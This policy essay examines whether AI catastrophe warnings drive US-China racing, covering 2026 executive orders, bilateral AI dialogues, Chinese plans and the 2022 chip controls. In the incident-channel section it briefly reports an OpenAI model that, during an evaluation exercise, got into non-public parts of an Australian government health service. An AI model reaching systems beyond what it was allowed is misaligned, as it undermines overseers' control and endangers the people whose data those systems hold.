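The clearest case of a president using the race argument against a safety measure came on 21 May 2026, when the White House postponed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump was due to sign that afternoon. According to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), the order would have told agencies to use AI to strengthen the government's network defences, and would have set up a voluntary system for officials to look at new models before release. Scripps News traces the push for some kind of vetting to banks and other institutions alarmed at how good AI had become at finding flaws in software. Administration officials had also talked repeatedly about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability.

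Lawfare reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that America was "leading China" and that he had postponed the order because he thought it would endanger that lead.

Trump himself gave China as his reason, which no decision-maker quite did in the earlier cases. But there are other explanations. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Musk and David Sacks had spoken to Trump before he put the order on hold, and Fortune (2026) attributes his change of mind to lobbying by technology billionaires. Some of Nextgov's sources said the reason was that several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony. If the lobbying changed his mind, China may have been the argument that persuaded him, or only a reason that was easier to give reporters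 afterwards than pressure from the industry.

The victory was also brief, as the White House released a version of the order on 2 June, 12 days after the postponement. It asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The lobbying may have weakened the text, but the plan was already voluntary before the postponement.

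A 30-day review needn't shrink America's research lead, because it delays only the release of a finished model, and the developers can go on training the next one in the meantime. The delay is about a seventh of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average, and the company would lose a month of sales. A review that also stopped training could shrink the research lead.

The administration later circulated a draft order that would have created a self-regulatory organisation for the companies that build the most advanced models. It stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Plans like this can stall for many reasons, and without knowing who objected and why, we can't conclude that the race argument stalled this one too.

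### Is deregulation "mutually assured"?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, published in August 2025, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the reasoning behind such decisions the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each extra month of speed helps national security more than removing any danger through oversight would. Abiri thinks this belief has become a dominant approach to AI policy. He also thinks it fails even if national security is the only goal, because a country that gives up its safeguards to get ahead encourages its rival to do the same, which leaves both more exposed.

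The belief depends on three promises, according to Abiri, and he rejects all of them.

- *Deregulation will give a country a lasting lead.* Abiri replies that AI spreads too quickly, and that the gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
- *Deregulation will speed up innovation.* Abiri replies that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and compares them with the environmental standards that he credits with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD.
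- *Deregulation will make the country safer.* Abiri replies that it makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, spreads the ability to make biological weapons after that, and in the long term leads countries to deploy AGI that they can't control.

The reply about the lead is partly right. The 9% and 2% figures come from Stanford University's AI Index and are based on votes from a website where users pick the better of two chatbot answers. Users can rate two models about equally even when the models' abilities differ a lot, as the British and American hacking tests of Kimi K3 suggest. Still, a seven-month lead is short, and permanently giving up safeguards to gain a few months looks like a bad trade.

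The reply about innovation is the weakest. As Abiri acknowledges in a footnote, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment. A car maker required to cut emissions can invent a better engine, but it is less clear what a 30-day wait would lead an AI company to invent. Some regulation probably does slow companies down, and its supporters have a stronger case if they argue that the delay is worth it.

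The thesis only partly describes what American governments have done. Trump's orders of January and December 2025 fit it well, but the Senate's vote to protect state laws, SB 53 and the order of June 2026 do not. Legislators in California and in Congress voted for regulation, or at least for letting states regulate, while the race argument was more effective with a single executive whom companies could lobby in person. This pattern rests on a handful of cases, and Newsom's signing of SB 53 is an exception. Because all these decisions are American, they can't show whether deregulation is mutual.

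The cases give even less support to the view that warnings of catastrophe cause racing. SB 1047 and the June 2026 order both began as responses to a danger. In each, people argued for speed to defeat the warning, and there is no sign that the warning had prompted them to want speed.

### The first talks with China

Warnings have also brought the two governments together. In early November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the United States and China joined more than two dozen other governments in declaring that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Two weeks later Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI risks.

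American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the meeting produced no joint statement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate change. The American side, led by the White House National Security Council and the State Department, treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

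In November 2024, in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must stay in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the most specific promise the two countries had made about AI, and an easy one, because neither president wanted a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without him. Each side still benefits from knowing that the other agrees. Little cooperation followed until 2026, according to an AFP report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

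### What Mythos changed

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. AFP described Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had withheld from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it, as part of the background to the summit. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a "protocol", in particular "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models".

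Bessent's remark helps explain why this warning could lead to talks. A criminal gang with a model like Mythos could attack a bank in Shanghai as easily as one in New York, so both governments lose if such models spread, whichever is ahead. An extinction warning also describes a shared danger, but officials can doubt the warning or hope the danger is far off, whereas Mythos already existed and its maker was afraid to release it.

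It is hard to say how much Mythos mattered, though. Trump and Xi were already meeting to discuss trade, and talks on AI were easy for both to agree to. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Those partnerships can't explain an agreement made in May, and the explanation flatters China. But it shows that one side may read an offer to talk about safety as a sign of weakness.

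The race continued alongside the talks. Only about a week after the Beijing summit, Trump postponed the executive order, citing the US lead over China. The same model had helped to produce both that order and the agreement to talk with China.

### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

The Beijing discussion had produced no signed agreement on guardrails, and The Next Web, a technology news site, later dismissed it in the headline of Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). The next attempt began on the weekend of 19 September, when Chinese and American teams discussed AI during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, terms diplomats often use for meetings that end without agreement.

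On the morning of his Washington summit with Xi, 24 September, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). This was a poor description of China's public position. At the White House that day, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

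The summit nevertheless produced a forum for discussing the risks and benefits of AI, called the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and a channel for the governments to alert each other to AI incidents. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News reports. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, soon wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in a post quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

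The channel could be valuable, but neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A recent case shows the difficulty. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any individual's records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials would have had to decide whether this was serious enough to report, and if they reported it, Chinese officials would have had to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered it.

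Christopher LaRoche points to the Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow, but argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical accident for an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) discusses his article.

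Who runs the talks may also matter. Trade negotiators now do most of the coordinating, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai that cites Reuters. They have the advantage of meeting often and knowing each other, but they are responsible for AI safety while also bargaining over tariffs and soybeans. The analysis predicts that the talks will lean towards trade matters such as export controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' support provides "a channel rather than a process" unless the two countries have agencies that can test models, set thresholds and authorise a response.

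The dialogue has met at least once if the September exchange counts as a session. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls that exchange the first AI dialogue between the two countries, presumably meaning the first under Trump. The White House seems to count it too, since it promised the "next" exchange by November. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, but neither Xinhua's nor AsiaOne's account of that summit mentions a session of the dialogue.

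### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

In a speech before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes reports that China's public summary of the plans for the dialogue left out both subjects.

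Afterwards, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo Finance is a minor financial site, and it is unclear what the guardrails would be. Trump said he and Xi had talked about superintelligence without getting into what the word meant.

The promise about military AI has a better source, but only an American one. Bessent told CNBC that both presidents agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. In the same interview he said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", a much weaker promise. The first version would prohibit a drone from picking out and destroying a truck by itself, but the second probably wouldn't, because one truck isn't a major action. Xinhua's account includes Xi's general call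 for human control of AI but no military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

None of this is binding, because there is no treaty, no inspection and no penalty for breaking a promise. The limits on chips that the Commerce Department issued three days before the summit do have the force of law. Bessent said that competition wouldn't affect the military agreement, and that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

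The talks still matter to whether warnings lead to racing, because in the race models two states can settle on mutual restraint if each expects the other to hold back, and regular contact is one way to build that expectation. But neither country has yet promised to hold back from building anything.

### The alarm of autumn 2026

Critics who think that warnings push governments to race could hardly ask for a better test than the autumn of 2026. In September a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. If such warnings make governments want the technology more, some sign of it should have appeared over the next few months. These were the main responses in Washington:

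- On 13 September, Trump played down the need for government checks on AI and said that he didn't want to give up America's edge over China, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The next day he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported.
- Some House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).
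- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The magazine Reason reports that it would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.
- On 24 September, Trump met Xi, and they set up the dialogue and the incident channel.
- On 4 October, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force on AI led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner.
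- In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China, Reuters reported.
- On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls.
- On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

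The Democrats' request and the Sanders–Casar bill both responded to the danger by trying to stop or limit AI, as the people giving the warnings wanted. The bill would go further than almost anything Congress has considered. Neither had much chance with a divided Congress and a hostile president.

The dialogue with China also counts as mild restraint, but the alarm didn't cause it. Trump and Xi had agreed to it in May, and by July Reuters was reporting plans for the September talks. At most, Coxon's resignation made it more embarrassing for either leader to leave the talks without a result.

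Trump's refusals to slow down come closest to racing in response to the warnings, but his reasons for wanting to win didn't depend on believing them. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported on 15 September that Altman, Amodei and other company leaders supported a coordinated slowdown, and that Trump and his allies dismissed the concerns as overblown or self-serving. Trump had already made the same argument about China in May, before the alarm. He also calls the danger a hoax, so he has not concluded from it that AI is too powerful to leave to a rival.

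The Super Intelligence Force is harder to classify. An intelligence chief might use it to watch for dangerous systems at home, or to find out how far along China is and how to beat it. Until the Force does something, it belongs in neither category. The chip rule was meant to hold China back, so it is part of the rivalry, but it doesn't make American companies build anything faster.

The critics could fairly cite one piece of evidence, Trump's statement to the United Nations in September that AI was now "super intelligence". Bostrom and others had made that term famous as the name of a danger. Trump seems to have kept the part of the idea that makes AI sound powerful and dropped the part that makes it sound deadly, as the critics say officials will do. But he may simply have liked the sound of the term. He applied it to AI in general, and no change in spending or the pace of development came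 with it.

By early December 2026, less than three months had passed since Coxon's resignation, which is a short time for a government to respond. Roosevelt received Einstein's letter about the atomic bomb in October 1939, but the Manhattan Project didn't begin until 1942. If the alarm did persuade someone in Washington or Beijing to build faster, the decision might well be secret, and outsiders might not learn of it for years.

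## Is China racing to superintelligence?

The Chinese government could secretly decide to race for superintelligence, but it would struggle to hide the work, which would probably take huge numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and many of the country's best researchers. Beijing's plans, Chinese spending and the stated aims of Chinese companies are therefore fairly good evidence about a large project, though they can't rule out a small secret one.

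### What the plans ask for

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the AI plan that first alarmed Washington. Its goals were for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (then about $150 billion). The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition, so China was competing. But these targets concern research and industry size, and China could meet them all without building AI that is smarter than people.

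The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known as AI Plus, is mostly about getting people to use AI. It covers crop breeding, care for the elderly and town planning. Its main numerical target is for adoption of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Transformer points out that the document doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

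AI Plus also encourages companies to release open-source models, and universities to give students course credit for open-source work. A government that expected one model to decide who dominates the world would probably keep its best work secret. But open source can also help a country that is behind win users, so China might drop this policy if it took the lead.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026 and which guides policy until 2030, mentions general AI. One clause tells officials to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in a LessWrong forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. The clause is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, according to the post. The consultancy Trivium China, in *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), calls the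 plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A commenter on the LessWrong post disagrees, saying the Chinese phrase has been in AI plans since 2017. The Politburo, a body of the Communist Party's senior leaders, also used it in April 2023.

Part of this disagreement is about translation. Transformer prefers "general-purpose artificial intelligence" for the Chinese term, 通用人工智能. An American who reads "AGI" may picture a machine that can replace most human experts, when the Chinese official meant a system that can do many different jobs. With either meaning, an instruction to "explore" paths sets no deadline and is far less than a commitment to a Manhattan Project.

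The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also finds that the plan prioritizes using AI throughout the economy. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which are available to everyone rather than won by anyone. That comparison may understate Beijing's enthusiasm, because Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. Arcesati also expects planners to bet heavily on robots and humanoids.

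### Money and computing power

American private investment in AI is about 23 times China's and the gap is still widening, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). This comparison leaves out Chinese state funding, so it overstates the difference in total spending. Funding for individual companies also differs widely. When Transformer compared the two countries, Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers, had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

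Transformer also reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute, a step Transformer considers necessary for any serious state project to build AGI. AI Plus does call for a national computing network and for breakthroughs in very large clusters of AI chips, but the network is meant to give everyone cheap access to compute, not to reserve it for one project. The government could still take over the chips, but training a single model is harder when the chips are spread across many places.

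Local governments are also building. The city of Beijing planned to add 50,000 petaflops of AI computing power in the second half of 2026, according to *China, long seen as the world's factory* (Deng, 2026). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. If the city is counting the 16-bit operations common in AI work, that equals roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Elon Musk's company xAI had about twice that many in one data centre in 2024. The article's headline calls the Chinese sites "token factories", after the fragments of text that models produce, so much of the new capacity may be for running models rather than training them.

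China's armed forces are buying AI too. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the Five-Year Plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems. In 2021 researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment and estimated that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on it. That estimate is old and excludes secret contracts. These purchases are good evidence of military competition, but they don't show that China is trying to build superintelligence, because a drone can find its own target without it.

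### What the companies want

The best evidence that China is racing to superintelligence comes from company heads. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and Transformer reports similar ambitions at Zhipu and Alibaba. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate aim. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, which supports his statement. But Alibaba also rents out computing power, so Wu has a reason to predict that everyone will need more of it.

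Chinese developers have since begun to talk openly about AI that improves itself, which might start an intelligence explosion. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improvement "a very plain idea". According to the post, Chinese companies now seem to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Alibaba is at least a partial exception.

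These ambitions don't show what the Chinese government wants, since OpenAI was pursuing AGI for years before Washington took much interest. But the Communist Party has more power over Chinese companies than an American president has over OpenAI, so it could probably turn a company's project into a national one faster than Washington could.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts that the Party thinks in those terms. He told Transformer that the Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that spreading AI through the economy suits China better than racing to superintelligence, because it has fewer advanced chips than America and less money to risk, but strong industries and plenty of specialised data.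 Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that making language models bigger will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, thinks AGI will need a body to act in the physical world.

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further than Sheehan or Ng, writing that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote this passage, are more cautious. They write that China isn't obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and they refer readers to an October 2025 NBC News report on Chinese interest in it.

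The people who make this case are not independent of one another. Liu, who wrote Transformer's article, is Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-author, and Rendall and colleagues cite them both. But other observers have reached similar conclusions. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) describes Chinese officials as obsessed with state control and adoption. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are racing "along other axes of progress".

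Ng's explanation is also less reassuring than it seems, because if China is holding back for lack of chips and money, it could start racing once it has them. More chips would make less difference if China were holding back because its leaders don't expect superintelligence or don't want it.

### What changed in 2026

Chinese officials and state media talked about dangerous AI more openly in 2026. In January People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's main newspaper, published a conversation about superintelligence between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The commentator said some developed countries were developing it at full speed. Zeng replied that humanity must not let AI become an arms race and that it was better to slow down a little and make the foundations safe. A state-owned English-language newspaper ran a version in February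 as *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026), with a note that the views weren't necessarily its own. In July Zeng told a forum in Beijing that the risk of AI causing human extinction had always existed, the news site Guancha (2026) reported.

Xi was less dramatic when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run fast and steadily, according to China Central Television's *Xi Jinping Answers the Questions of the AI Age with Three Metaphors* (2026). Xinhua's commentary on the speech (2026) describes AI as an engine of growth that should remain a tool people can trust. The commentary calls for risk warnings and emergency plans but doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

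In September, Chen Yixin, the head of China's main intelligence agency, reportedly warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power (The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026)). This warning is about the regime's survival rather than humanity's, but the same fear could still make leaders wary of an AI they might not be able to control.

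The biggest change came on 16 November, when *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Some readers may see the article as the journal's opinion rather than a change in policy, and it didn't call for a slowdown. But it weakens the claim that Chinese officials think of AI only as a kind of electricity. If critics of existential-risk rhetoric are right, an article like this should make Beijing keener to build superintelligence, but by early December there was no public sign that it had.

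### How China received American talk

American ideas about superintelligence reach Chinese readers. In August 2026, *Human Existential Risk and Frontier AI Research* (Yu, 2026), a column on the website Sina Finance, summarised Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, including its picture of a technological contest between nations. In September, the state-run *Global Times* reported a warning by three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translated the report into English in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. Evidence that this coverage led to any Chinese decision is much harder to find.

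If the November 2024 call for an American Manhattan Project or the July 2025 AI Action Plan had pushed Beijing into a race, the next two major Chinese plans should show some trace of it. AI Plus, published a month after the Action Plan, contained no AGI project and developed a policy that China's premier, Li Qiang, had announced in March 2024, before either American document appeared. The Five-Year Plan, published seven months after AI Plus, contained half a sentence on general AI. Secret plans might differ, but the public ones suggest that Beijing did not change course.

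China's diplomats responded to the Action Plan by presenting China as the more cooperative power. Three days after its publication, Li proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned against letting AI become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Officials can't have prepared that proposal in three days, but the American plan made it easy to contrast the two countries' approaches. The organisation began work in July 2026 with 29 founding members, and Xi said that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo. China is still competing with the United States here, but over who writes the rules and whose technology poorer countries use.

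There is no known official Chinese reply to the Manhattan Project proposal. The closest scholarly reply is *Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy*, a 2025 article by Su and Jia, two researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They argue that comparing AI with nuclear weapons hides differences in how the two technologies work, and that treating the rivalry as a new Cold War leaves out every other country. An official who accepted this argument would have little reason to copy a project modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb.

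Beijing was also polite but noncommittal about Trump's new name for AI, "Super Intelligence". The White House spoke of an agreement on the term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the U.S. formulation", according to *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

Extinction warnings had persuaded few of the elite students whom Corvino and Li surveyed in April 2024. The 1,028 respondents, from Peking and Tsinghua universities, ranked AI the least likely of several causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also put AI last in a similar poll, so the ranking isn't peculiar to China. But only 17% of the students thought AI could threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. In an American poll with similar wording, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat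 likely to cause extinction.

Most of the students (61%) doubted that AI would be safe unless China and the United States worked together. The students had given their WeChat account details to be paid, so some may have chosen politically safe answers. The survey also predates nearly all the Chinese warnings of 2026, and opinions may have changed since.

China's response to chip restrictions is easier to see than its response to speeches in Washington. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Analysts at Fudan University think China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies that it considers insecure. The restrictions can't fully explain China's effort to make more of its own chips, because that effort was already under way in 2015. But unlike the speeches, they changed what Chinese companies could buy.

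Official Chinese complaints often combine objections to US race rhetoric with objections to US restrictions. In June 2026 a People's Daily commentary accused "some people" in the United States of a "zero-sum mentality", but its examples were limits on investment, chips and cloud computing (Tian (2026), in *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). Race rhetoric may matter mainly because it affects how Beijing interprets such measures. A chip ban looks more threatening when the government imposing it has said it wants global dominance.

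### When a false belief could come true

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the American story takes hold. That would require Chinese leaders to believe that the United States was really trying to build superintelligence. They probably believe this to some extent, since People's Daily has published much the same claim. American actions are less consistent than American speeches, though. Washington has not launched a Manhattan Project, and in 2026 it approved sales of some powerful Nvidia chips to Chinese companies.

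Chinese leaders would also have to think that coming second would be intolerable, and there is little public evidence that they do. A government that expects AI to work like electricity can let a rival build it first and catch up later. The *Qiushi* article suggests that some people in the Party now take an intelligence explosion seriously, but a reader who accepts its warning has a reason to fear a Chinese superintelligence as much as an American one. The article would be more likely to encourage a race if its readers concluded that China could control such a system and America couldn't.

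China would then need the means to compete. Its companies have the ambition and much of the talent, but they have far less money than their American rivals and too few advanced chips. This could change even if the Chinese government doesn't change its mind about superintelligence, because China is building up its computing power for other reasons.

Finally, Washington would have to respond to the Chinese effort by speeding up, which would confirm Beijing's fears. This is the condition closest to being met, since many American officials and politicians already assume that China is racing. They might treat an ordinary expansion of Chinese data centres as proof. Better evidence would be a government order to pool the country's chips, a forced merger of its leading laboratories or an end to the release of its best models. Moonshot's decision to let anyone download Kimi K3 is evidence that China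 is not racing.

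## Did fear of advanced AI cause the 2022 chip controls?

The United States announced its controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, nearly eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In May 2023, *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, an article in the left-wing American magazine Jacobin, argued that "longtermists" had been key players in the decision. Longtermists give great moral weight to people who will live in the far future, and many worry about extinction. The publication Transformer traces Biden's policy partly to officials' belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently. If these accounts are right, the controls may be the best example so far of fear of catastrophe adding to the rivalry with China.

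But fear of what China would do with powerful AI is different from fear that nobody could control the technology, and only the second gives officials a reason to worry about American laboratories too. Jacobin blurs these fears by describing the risk as advanced AI "falling into the hands of authoritarian regimes". They overlap, since a dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent might count as an existential catastrophe, but many people worry about what Beijing would do with AI without ever thinking about extinction.

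### What officials said at the time

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons at length in the rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also objected to China's use of AI to monitor its own citizens. Four of the 28 Chinese organisations that faced wider restrictions under the rule had been on a US blacklist since 2015 because officials linked their supercomputers to work on nuclear explosives. BIS noted China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 but did not mention AGI or the danger of losing control of AI.

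Officials took the same position in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, said he wanted to keep sensitive technology from China's "military, intelligence, and security services".

These statements are good evidence that military worries were part of the motive, but weaker evidence that they were the only motive. BIS has legal authority to restrict exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy, so its lawyers would probably have used those terms whatever officials said in private. Some observers thought the stated reasons were too small for such a large measure. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) quotes one analyst who expected economic costs to China "well out of proportion"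 to the military and intelligence concerns. Gregory Allen gave a broader interpretation in the title of his CSIS analysis, *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had been more open about the ambition three weeks before the rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had been content to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in key technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Washington had been able to let China buy better chips each time American ones improved, because the gap stayed the same, but under the new approach any Chinese progress was a loss. In *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), the law firm Covington &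 Burling treated the speech as a preview of the controls.

Sullivan was plainly describing a race, but he didn't mention AGI or extinction. He listed AI alongside microelectronics and quantum computing, and gave biotechnology and clean energy similar importance. As an example of what export controls could achieve, he said Russia had resorted to using dishwasher chips in its military equipment.

Sullivan also went further than the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, which had advised in March 2021 that the US stay two generations ahead of China in chips. The commission's argument was likewise about national competition. "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", it wrote (quoted in Transformer). Sullivan gave his 2022 speech at a summit of the commission's successor, which Schmidt also backed. Four days earlier that successor,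 the Special Competitive Studies Project (2022), had published a report on the contest between democracies and autocracies.

Tarun Chhabra, who was in charge of technology policy at the National Security Council, made the public remark that comes closest to suggesting an AI motive. Asked about new limits on Nvidia's chips a week before the rule, at an event recorded in Brookings' *Global China* (2022), he said the government was concerned about what some countries might do with them in modelling, large language models and "obviously, weapons development as well". Few politicians were talking about language models in September 2022, so Chhabra was paying unusually close attention to AI. But his concern need not have been about AGI, since a language model far short of it can help a spy agency sort through intercepted messages.

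### The people who designed the controls

Several officials who worked on the controls came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded CSET's launch in 2019 with a $55 million grant. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom ran. After leading CSET, he held a senior national security post in the White House science office in 2021 and 2022.

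Transformer takes its account of this network from the magazine WIRED. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, supports much of that account. Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan had co-authored CSET reports that called for tighter control over the flow of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. By 2021 all three were working for Biden, as was Chris McGuire, who had led research at Schmidt's commission. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy who secured the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments.

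Jacobin has a point, since people from an institution funded out of concern for global catastrophes helped to write the most important American policy on Chinese AI. But a think tank's staff needn't share its funder's reasons, and these people had more conventional ones available. Matheny had also run a research agency for the American intelligence services, and Buchanan had written books about cyberattacks between states. The same person can worry about both Chinese missiles and extinction, and we can't tell from their career which worry produced a given memo.

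CSET's earlier advice is more informative than its staff's careers, because it shows how they reasoned. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* called AI chips "not yet a promising target". The think tank argued that if America cut off the chips first, the targeted countries would invest in making their own, and America and its allies would lose their advantage in the supply chain. It recommended restricting manufacturing equipment first. The Wire China reports that Biden's team followed much the same order, starting work on equipment during the presidential transition and later extending the plan to AI chips. This is a strategy for keeping an industrial lead, and it would appeal even to someone with no concern about superintelligence.

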